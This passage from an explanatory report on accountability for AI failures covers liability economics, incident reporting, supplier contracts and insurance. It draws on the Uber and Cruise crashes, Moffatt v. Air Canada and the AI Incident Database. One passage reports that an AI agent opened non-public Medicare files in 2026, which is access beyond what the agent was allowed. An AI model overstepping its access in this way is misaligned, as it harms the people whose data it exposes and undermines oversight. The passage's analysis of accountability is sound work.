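The second is that an aggregate rate doesn't always settle an individual claim. Suppose a careless update raises injuries from ten a year to forty, and the chain is to blame only for the extra thirty. Without further evidence, each injured customer can show only a 75% chance that the update caused her injury. A good record might show which mistakes the update caused. Otherwise the chain could compensate all forty customers in full, or pay each 75% of her losses.

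Finally, a deployer can use a published rate as an excuse. The chain could tell the woman in hospital that it had always said 1 renewal in 10,000 would go wrong, and hers did. That treats the acceptable failure rate as permission to ignore the failures within it. Nyholm and Lang, writing about healthcare AI whose workings nobody can inspect, argue that the people involved should voluntarily take some responsibility even for harms that aren't strictly their fault. This is a sensible way to treat the remaining failures, but a deployer could withdraw a voluntary promise after an expensive mistake. To count as accountability in Bovens's sense, the promise would have to be binding, for instance as a condition of the deployer's licence.

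### When the wrong person takes the blame

Sometimes the wrong person answers for a failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

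Misplaced accountability is harder to notice than absent accountability. A victim who gets no answer may complain, but when accountability is misplaced, there has been an inquiry and perhaps a punishment, so the case appears closed. Suppose the pharmacy chain requires a pharmacist to approve 1,500 of the agent's renewals in an eight-hour day, which gives her about 19 seconds for each. If she misses a dangerous dose and the chain dismisses her, someone has borne the consequences, but her replacement will have just as little time to check each renewal.

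ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* (2026) quotes business executives who see this risk in their own field. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that employees given a long queue and little explanation will "just click through", and then take the blame for decisions the system had in effect already made. She would hold the executive who approved the agent's role responsible for that design, and the employee responsible only for decisions she is really able to make. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for approving a renewal if she had the time, information and authority to refuse it.

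The first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car shows how hard the test can be to apply. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control, and had recently cut the human operators in each test car from two to one.

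That operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber criminally. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

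Vasquez bore some of the blame, and Uber faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests. There was also little evidential gap, because federal investigators published detailed reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that a later researcher identified 24 sources of risk in an analysis of the first pedestrian death, using official reports of a kind that most AI incidents never get. The criminal blame was misplaced. Only the operator faced prosecution, although Uber alone could have changed the software, restored the braking or put a second person in the car.

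### Two cases without a driver

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site stated that the airline did not give this reduction after travel. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

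In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

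Air Canada had in effect claimed that there was an accountability gap, and the tribunal found none. The tribunal could identify who was responsible, had the authority to judge the case and could make the airline pay. It also had evidence, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. But the tribunal examined only one conversation, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. It did not have to decide how many other customers, if any, received the same wrong answer. A deployer can therefore be held fully accountable for one failure without having to account for how often its system fails.

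Moffatt knew that something had gone wrong, but a person whose file an AI agent has opened may notice nothing. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Accountability for such an intrusion can't begin until somebody discovers it. If the developer discovers it first, only the developer can explain it, and nobody else knows to ask. The forum can't investigate until the developer notifies it, and the public may have to wait even longer for a hearing.

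An accountability gap can close later, but the delay can do lasting damage. If a company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and an intrusion goes unnoticed for 40, the logs from the start of the intrusion are permanently lost. A deployer that reports every failure promptly leaves a smaller gap than one that gives an equally full account a year later.

### What followed 962 incidents

Three cases are too few to show how often anyone answers for an AI failure. Richards and colleagues looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database. When they downloaded it in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, mostly from the media. They classified every incident by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read the material on 48 incidents where the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response, and compared similar incidents with and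 without responses.

The AI Incident Database defines a response as a public, official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. It would typically explain what happened, why, and what the organisation is doing to put things right and prevent a recurrence. This is close to the first part of Bovens's definition, the duty to explain. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports the editors had tagged as responses met the database's definition. The rest recorded reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from the companies.

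Some of those comments shifted the blame. When a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model themselves. Even the five official responses gave other developers little to learn from. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, for example, the company promised improvement in a blog post but gave few details.

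Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. A single organisation both developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response.

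The comparison is limited because the responses to deepfakes by unknown people came from victims, schools and lawmakers. Those responses show that the public demanded accountability, but they can't show that a responsible party provided it. The percentages are also based on only 48 incidents. The study does establish that naming the developer and deployer is not enough to ensure accountability. Both were known in 71.5% of the incidents, yet official explanations were extremely rare.

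A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. When Tay harmed users, Microsoft wrote a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on only two cases. They found clearer signs that outside pressure works. Seven of the incidents with responses involved a company that had deployed its own system and harmed users. In three of these, the authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In most of the other four, the response was insubstantial. Detroit's police announced new safeguards on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

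The database can't show how common any of this is among AI failures generally. Its reports are almost all in English and disproportionately cover surprising or controversial events, and a few editors submitted many of them. Companies may also have compensated victims privately or fixed faults without announcing it, so more companies may have acted than the five official responses suggest. But a private settlement gives other deployers no information about the failure and other victims no reason to suspect that the same system harmed them.

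## Why an accountability gap weakens the incentive to prevent failures

A company that doesn't have to explain or pay for the injuries it causes has less to gain from preventing them. The usual way to reason about this incentive comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in Manhattan, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak.

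A federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if she did (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

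The Hand formula describes what a company ought to do, while *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models what a company will do if it considers only its own costs. If the company spends x on care, an accident has probability p(x) and causes harm h, so the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company that always pays for the harm faces the same expected cost, so the level of care that minimizes its own cost also minimizes society's.

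An accountability gap breaks that match. Let q be the chance that somebody detects a harm, traces it to the company and makes the company pay. The company's own expected cost is now

$$x + q\,p(x)\,h$$

so it buys a safeguard only if the safeguard costs less than q times the harm it would prevent.

In the pharmacy example, the agent injures ten customers a year. Suppose the average injury, deaths included, does $500,000 of harm, which is about half the average implied by the earlier figures but keeps the arithmetic simple. The harm then comes to $5 million a year. For $2 million a year the chain could add a check against each patient's latest blood tests, which would halve the injuries. The check prevents $2.5 million of harm, so it is worth buying, but whether the chain buys it depends on q:

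| q | Yearly cost to the chain without the check | Yearly cost with the check | Does the chain buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 0.8 | $4 million | $4 million | No difference |
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | $3.25 million | No |
| 0.2 | $1 million | $2.5 million | No |

At q = 0.2, the check would save the chain only $0.5 million in payments. The chain would turn down the check if it cost more than that, even though society would gain from it at any price below $2.5 million. Managers who turn down a $2 million check may not be callous, since it would cost the chain more than it saves.

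The threshold of 0.8 assumes strict liability, where care is no defence. Under a negligence rule, a chain that bought the check would owe nothing, having taken reasonable care, while a chain that hadn't could owe damages for all ten injuries. Buying the check would then save q × $5 million, so the chain would buy it if q exceeded 0.4. Shavell shows that negligence creates a stronger incentive for this reason. But if courts charge the chain only for the five injuries that the check would have prevented, the threshold is 0.8 again. At q = 0.2, the chain doesn't buy the check under either rule.

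Under a negligence rule, customers also bear the cost of the five injuries a year that happen despite the check. Since the chain pays for none of them, it has less reason to ask whether the agent should handle the riskiest patients at all.

### What lowers q

Several moderate obstacles can together make q very low. Suppose the customer or her doctor suspects the prescription in 60% of injuries, records link the injury to the agent in 60% of those cases, and 55% of the customers with such records obtain compensation. Multiplying these shares gives a q of about 0.2. Perfect records would raise it only to 0.33, and all three shares would have to reach about 93% for q to pass 0.8.

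The value of q has been lower than that in medicine. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared malpractice claims with the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals. Reviewers judged that negligent care had injured 280 of these patients. Only eight of them had filed a claim, so at most eight can have won one.

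Missing logs make it hard to establish the cause of an injury. Suppose 40 customers a year go to hospital after an overdose, and the agent's mistakes cause ten of those overdoses. Without a log, each customer can show only a 25% chance that the agent caused hers. Courts traditionally require more than 50%, so the chain would pay nobody. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the chain would pay each of the 40 a quarter of her losses. The total would be $5 million, which equals the harm the agent caused. But the court would need a reliable failure rate to know that the agent caused ten of the 40 injuries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI developers disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that liability is hard to establish when something goes wrong.

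Splitting the damages among several firms can also weaken the incentive, even when q is 1. If the developer and the chain each pay half, the $2 million check saves each of them only $1.25 million, so neither buys it alone. A contract to share the cost could solve the problem, because each would pay $1 million and come out ahead. Without a contract, each has reason to wait for the other to buy the check.

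### When the loss is larger than the company

Even a company that is certain to lose in court can't pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, the accident is no worse than one that does $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in harm, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

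The same limit matters for common-cause failures. The bad update described earlier injured a hundred customers in a day, which at $500,000 each is $50 million of harm. If this happens once in ten years, the expected harm is $5 million a year. If a small developer with $10 million in assets were liable, its expected loss would be only $1 million a year. Sending each update to a few branches first might cost $2 million a year and prevent 90% of the harm. That would save society $4.5 million a year but the developer only $0.9 million, so the developer would send updates to every branch at once.

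Insurance could make up the difference, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the developer insured itself for the full $50 million, 80% of its premium would cover losses it could never have paid. Insurance also makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see how careful it is and charge accordingly. Shavell points out that an insurer can more easily check whether a company has installed a safety device than how well it trains its staff. An insurer could probably confirm that an AI developer releases updates in stages, but would find it harder to judge how seriously its engineers take a worrying test result.

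Governments sometimes deliberately limit what companies must pay for the harm they cause. US law, for example, caps the nuclear industry's liability for a reactor accident. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap makes it easier to compensate victims quickly but does not limit the harm itself.

If the only problem is that some injurers escape liability, courts can charge the others more. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that damages above the actual harm are normally justified only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The correct amount is the harm divided by q. At q = 0.2, the chain would pay $2.5 million for each of the two injuries a year traced to it, or $5 million a year, so it would buy the check. The remedy fails if the company can't afford the larger payment. It also requires a court to estimate how many injuries nobody found, and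 it gives the company a stronger reason to hide injuries.

### Failures that nobody reports

Companies that face no consequences for hiding failures can also make the failure rate look better than it is, because an unreported failure drops out of the numerator. Suppose the chain's staff report 80% of wrong renewals, and the chain then starts disciplining branches with many reports. The share falls to 30%. Over the same period a bad update doubles the true number:

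| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that staff report | 80% | 30% |
| Reported wrong renewals | 800 | 600 |

The reported failure rate has fallen by a quarter, while the agent has become twice as dangerous. A rival chain that reported all of its 1,000 mistakes would look worse than this one, although its customers would be safer. The lower rate may also mislead the first chain's managers, who could cut back on checking because the problem seems to be shrinking.

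Regulators can limit the damage from underreporting by measuring how complete the reports are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Analysts can use such an estimate to correct the count for unreported collisions. The reports come from more than ten sources, so a collision can still be recorded if one group doesn't report it.

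### Cruise's missing sentence

The robotaxi crash described earlier happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The car, operated by General Motors subsidiary Cruise, stopped after running over a pedestrian, but its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires a written account of such a crash within a day and an update after ten days. Both must cover what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise records that the company's first two reports omitted the dragging. Cruise added it on November 3, after California had withdrawn the company's permission to operate without drivers.

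Cruise did share some of the evidence. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees tried to show NHTSA a video the morning after the crash, but technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing, and the employees didn't mention it. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video later that day but didn't correct its written report for a month. The company later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the investigation.

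Regulators and prosecutors responded in several ways:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped Cruise from carrying passengers without a driver, and Cruise suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) reports.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty.
- Federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 fine and agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met their conditions for three years.
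- California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, though it gave cost and growing competition as its reasons. A model of deterrence that includes only fines and damages therefore leaves out the largest penalty.

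The crash was also unusually easy to discover, since it happened on a public street and put a woman in hospital. When Cruise reviewed its older reports, it found four more that needed further detail about the crash or the software's part in it. They described low-speed crashes with no severe injuries, which outsiders had little reason to investigate. The incomplete reports suggest that a regulator relying on a company's own account is most likely to miss something in minor crashes like these, though they don't prove that Cruise was systematically hiding crashes.

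NHTSA also required Cruise to report its miles by postcode, its known traffic violations and its major software updates for at least two years. Cruise had to name its safety measures and the levels at which it would expand or cut back its service. After one dishonest report, the regulator demanded the information it would need to calculate a failure rate and hold the company to a limit.

### Does liability make people more careful?

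The evidence from other fields is mixed, and some of it contradicts the simple model.

For decades, active-duty US service members could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while family members treated in the same hospitals could. *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the two groups and also uses the closure of base hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care where everyone could sue. When patients couldn't sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors apparently responded to the threat of lawsuits by ordering more care, but that care didn't detectably make patients safer.

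Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared rates of adverse events at hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with rates in other states. Patient safety gradually got worse in the states with new caps. Both studies may be right, since military doctors who are immune from lawsuits still answer to commanders and can lose their licences.

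Research on driving has focused on no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less scope to sue the other driver. Landes (1982), in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents*, estimated that the strictest of these laws raised fatal accidents by 10 to 15%. Loughran (2001), in a RAND study, found no significant effect on accident rates. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) analysed state data from 1970 to 1998 and found that no-fault laws increased deaths. States that adopted no-fault differed from the others in many ways, which may explain why the findings vary with the method.

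Shavell himself doubts that lawsuits make drivers much more careful, because drivers already fear being hurt or prosecuted. Yet car accidents account for about half of US lawsuits over injuries and other civil wrongs. He also cites estimates that administering the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive, so a rule that deters very little can be an expensive way to compensate people.

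Greater product liability can even make accidents more common. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect to recover their losses from the manufacturer. This fits a fuller version of Shavell's model, in which victims can also prevent accidents.

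These studies give good reason to doubt that more lawsuits reliably mean fewer injuries. They are weaker evidence about what happens when nobody is accountable, because each covers a change in one form of accountability that left others in place. Drivers and pilots also risk their own lives, while the pharmacy's managers don't take the agent's prescriptions. Customers can do little to prevent a mistake they can't see. The incentive from accountability may therefore matter more for the pharmacy than for a driver or a pilot, but these results don't measure the size of that effect.

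### Reputation as a substitute

A company may prevent failures to protect its reputation, or because its engineers and pharmacists take pride in their work. At q = 0.2, the blood-test check costs the chain $1.5 million a year more than it saves in payments. If each of the five injuries it prevents would otherwise cost the chain $300,000 in lost business, the chain would break even on the check without any change in the law.

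Shavell accepts that customers' buying decisions can replace liability if customers know how dangerous each company's product is, because they will pay less for a riskier one. If they know only the industry's average risk, a company can't charge more for a safer product, and in his model it spends nothing on safety. Pharmacy customers are closer to this second case, since they can't compare the failure rates of two chains' agents. Pedestrians and other strangers have even less influence, because they never bought the product.

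In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation may already improve safety so much that liability isn't worth its cost. Their argument is persuasive where failures are visible and investigators publish what they find, as with airliners. But reputation depends on someone detecting the failure and naming the company responsible, so hidden injuries and missing logs weaken reputational pressure as well as liability. Professional pride is more robust because it can work when nobody outside is watching, but it is harder to rely on when the people who see the mistakes don't control the budget.

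### Why aviation protects people who report mistakes

Punishment can also discourage people from reporting failures that others need to know about. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

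The FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

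Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, states that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase shows how little the authorities had been told before the law, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

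Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems try to support both learning and punishment, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reporting. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. For AI, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) recommends making reports compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for less serious ones.

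The pharmacy chain could protect staff who report a wrong renewal and still compensate the customer. Giving the chain itself an incentive to report is harder. Suppose it must pay $500,000 for every injury it reports, and an injury it hides has a 20% chance of coming to light. Hiding the injury then costs an average of $100,000. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, a regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $2 million for each concealed injury it discovers. Combining a large penalty for concealment with ordinary compensation for reported injuries avoids much of the conflict between learning from failures and punishing them. If penalties have little effect on companies, then fear of penalties is also unlikely to be suppressing many reports.

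### Keeping out a safer system

Accountability can also do harm if it applies more strictly to a machine than to the people it would replace. Suppose the agent's logs make every one of its injuries traceable, while only a fifth of the pharmacists' injuries lead to a payment:

| | Injuries a year | Harm | q | The employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 30 | $15 million | 0.2 | $3 million |
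| Agent | 10 | $5 million | 1 | $5 million |

If the chain considered only liability, it would keep the pharmacists, and 20 more customers a year would get hurt than with the agent. The chain would still choose the agent, because it saves $19 million a year in labour. A hospital considering a system that prevents mistakes but saves no labour might turn it down.

Improving the tracing of human errors as well is a better remedy than weakening the agent's logs, which would remove the reason to make the agent safer. Where better tracing isn't practical, a government could subsidise the safer system. Damages far above the harm would make the problem worse. Shavell warns that a company whose expected payments exceed the harm it does may spend too much on precautions or give up a worthwhile activity.

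### Four combinations

A deployer's failure rate can be low or high, and accountability for its failures can be clear or absent:

| | Clear accountability | No accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Low failure rate | Few injuries, and the deployer loses money if they increase | Few injuries, but the deployer saves money by dropping safeguards |
| High failure rate | Many injuries, with explanations and compensation, and pressure to improve or withdraw | Many injuries, little pressure to prevent them, and possibly no record of them |

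A low failure rate may not last without accountability. Suppose the pharmacy chain bought the blood-test check when it launched the agent, and injures only five people a year. A new manager could save $2 million a year by dropping the check, which would double the number of customers injured. At q = 0.2, the extra injuries would add $0.5 million in payments, so the chain would still gain $1.5 million a year. The manager could also shorten the tests that follow each update, or ask each pharmacist to review more renewals. None of these decisions would change the failure rate the chain published at launch. Customers would be relying on the chance that professional pride or a cautious legal department would prevent them.

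Clear accountability with a high failure rate is better for the victims and gives those in the chain of responsibility a reason to improve. It can still be a bad arrangement, because compensation doesn't undo a death and a profitable company may prefer to keep paying compensation rather than prevent failures.

Accountability also works badly when nobody knows the failure rate. To apply the Hand formula, a court needs to know how likely an injury was with and without the safeguard, and a count of injuries is a poor substitute for those probabilities. Suppose the licensing board expects ten injuries a year and the chain has 14. If the agent is no worse than before, chance alone would produce 14 or more injuries in about one year in seven. If the agent has deteriorated and now injures an average of 14 people a year, the chain would still have ten or fewer injuries in more than one year in six.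 The count of wrong renewals is much more informative, because a rise from 1,000 to 1,400 is far too large to be due to chance. A board that sees only the injuries could easily fine a careful chain or clear a careless one because of chance variation.

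## Who pays for AI failures under current contracts, insurance and law

The person injured by an AI failure bears the loss first and is often never compensated. If the pharmacy chain pays for only a fifth of the injuries its agent causes, patients, their families and their health insurers bear the cost of the rest. When a patient wins compensation, the chain can try to recover the money from its suppliers or its own insurer.

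Suppose a software vendor built the chain's agent on a language model rented from a large developer. The chain pays the vendor $2 million a year, and the vendor pays the developer $200,000 of that. The woman with failing kidneys sues the chain, because that is the company she dealt with, and wins $500,000.

### Contracts with suppliers

The chain will have trouble recovering any of the $500,000, because AI suppliers rarely guarantee that their products are accurate. According to Reworked, every major enterprise provider disclaims the accuracy of its outputs, excludes indirect losses and typically caps damages at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.

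Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* follow this pattern. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether an output suits the customer's purpose and whether a person should review it before use. The 12-month cap applies even to negligence and to harm Anthropic could have foreseen. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower.

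OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, state of users' agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set limits for their agents and review what they do. A separate clause states that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, so a pharmacy that let an agent renew prescriptions unsupervised would struggle to claim that OpenAI had promised it a safe agent. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make users responsible for every action its models take for them.

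Both companies do offer business customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover their legal bill if a third party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. The indemnity doesn't apply when the output injures someone, for example when a customer's agent prescribes an overdose.

Software vendors pass the risk on in much the same way. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* cites Splunk, whose terms make customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving what its AI agents do. Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its own AI features.

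Even a customer with a better contract may struggle to prove that the supplier broke it. A guide to UK contracts on Mondaq explains that suppliers usually promise reasonable care or good industry practice, which concern how they build an agent rather than how often it is right. A supplier that tested its agent properly can keep that promise and still supply an agent that makes dangerous mistakes. If the supplier skipped the tests, the customer must also show that this caused the mistake, which is difficult when the agent may not behave the same way twice.

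The next table uses assumptions that favor recovering losses along the chain. Patients receive full compensation, the vendor and the developer have both broken their contracts, each contract has a 12-month cap, and the courts treat compensation paid to patients as a direct loss.

| Who bears the loss | Ten separate injuries in a year | One bad update that injures 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | $3 million | $48 million |
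| Software vendor | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Model developer | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $5 million | $50 million |

If the chain can't prove a breach, it bears the whole loss in both cases. The caps matter most when one fault injures many people, because the suppliers' payments don't increase with the harm. If the developer caused the bad update, it would pay 0.4% of the damage, so these contracts give it almost no financial reason to test updates more carefully.

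Patients can avoid the caps by suing the developer directly, since they never agreed to its terms. But the customer may then have to reimburse the developer. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, since replaced, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications they had built on its models. The agreement's cap did not apply to that duty. A small vendor could therefore owe OpenAI far more for one injured patient than OpenAI could owe the vendor for an ordinary breach.

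Contracts can't remove every duty. A vendor's terms bind the vendor and the deployer but not the deployer's customers or a regulator, according to Astris Law's *AI agent liability*. An Australian court imposed A$44.7 million in penalties on the travel site Trivago for misleading conduct, some of which involved its hotel-ranking algorithm. In the United States, 49 states have adopted an electronic transactions law that lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. Companies can't override this rule by contract, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). Because the rule only reverses transactions, it could help someone whose agent books the wrong flight but not someone who has taken the wrong dose of a drug.

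A large customer may also negotiate. Mondaq suggests trial periods, higher caps and measurable standards for the agent's behaviour. The pharmacy chain might ask the vendor to promise no more than one wrong renewal in 10,000, measured on a monthly sample, and to refund its fees if the agent does worse. The vendor would then have to state an acceptable failure rate and pay for exceeding it. A corner pharmacy that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to get such a promise.

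### Insurance

If its suppliers won't pay, the chain can claim on its own insurance. A pharmacy would usually claim for a dispensing error under its professional liability policy. Its general liability policy covers other injuries and property damage. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, but Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) argues that many still cover losses that AI causes.

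Insurers have begun to close off this accidental cover. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for US insurers introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each removes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
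- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one in their policies. AIG, one of the insurers that sought permission, told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. Exclusions are also appearing in other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes, so the pharmacy chain should check its cover at every renewal.

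Insurers have good reason to be cautious because they rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He is more worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Such a fault would be a common-cause failure for insurers as well as deployers. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance.

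Some insurers sell separate AI cover instead. Cowbell plans to start offering a policy on January 1, 2027, for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy is designed to cover agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or produce unsafe outputs, and that it could pay for injuries.

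Buyers of AI insurance may have to tell the insurer exactly what they run. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a company's vendor switches models, its policy could cover only the old one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could apply to most language models if read literally, since Anthropic warned investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

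Insurers can also base a policy on a model's failure rate. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had started selling a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses the model before it is insured, and the policy pays if the model's performance later falls well below expectations, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. A single mistake would not trigger a payment.

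A policy like this gives a deployer a reason to measure failures, and it could cover much of the cost if the agent's performance got worse. But it would not cover the harm to the woman with failing kidneys if the agent's error rate was still its usual one in 10,000. The chain would need ordinary liability cover for the failures it had already decided to accept.

### What an injured person has to prove

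A patient who sues needs a legal theory, and each theory requires different evidence. The table lists the usual elements of each, though the details vary between countries and US states.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | What the woman would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and was careless, and this caused her loss | A careful chain would have checked her blood tests, and the check would have caught the dose |
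| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused her loss | The agent was less safe than the law requires |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity is one the law singles out as especially dangerous, and it caused her loss | The agent's renewal made her ill, whatever care the chain took |

Product liability is often strict too, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect despite taking care. Strict liability for harm caused by an activity itself typically covers activities such as blasting with explosives. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that imposes this kind of liability for using AI agents.

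Either side in a negligence case can cite the agent's failure rate. The chain might argue that it acted reasonably by choosing an agent that makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists. The woman might reply that the chain knew roughly how many people the agent would injure and still turned down the blood-test check. Under the Hand formula, her argument is stronger if the check was cheap.

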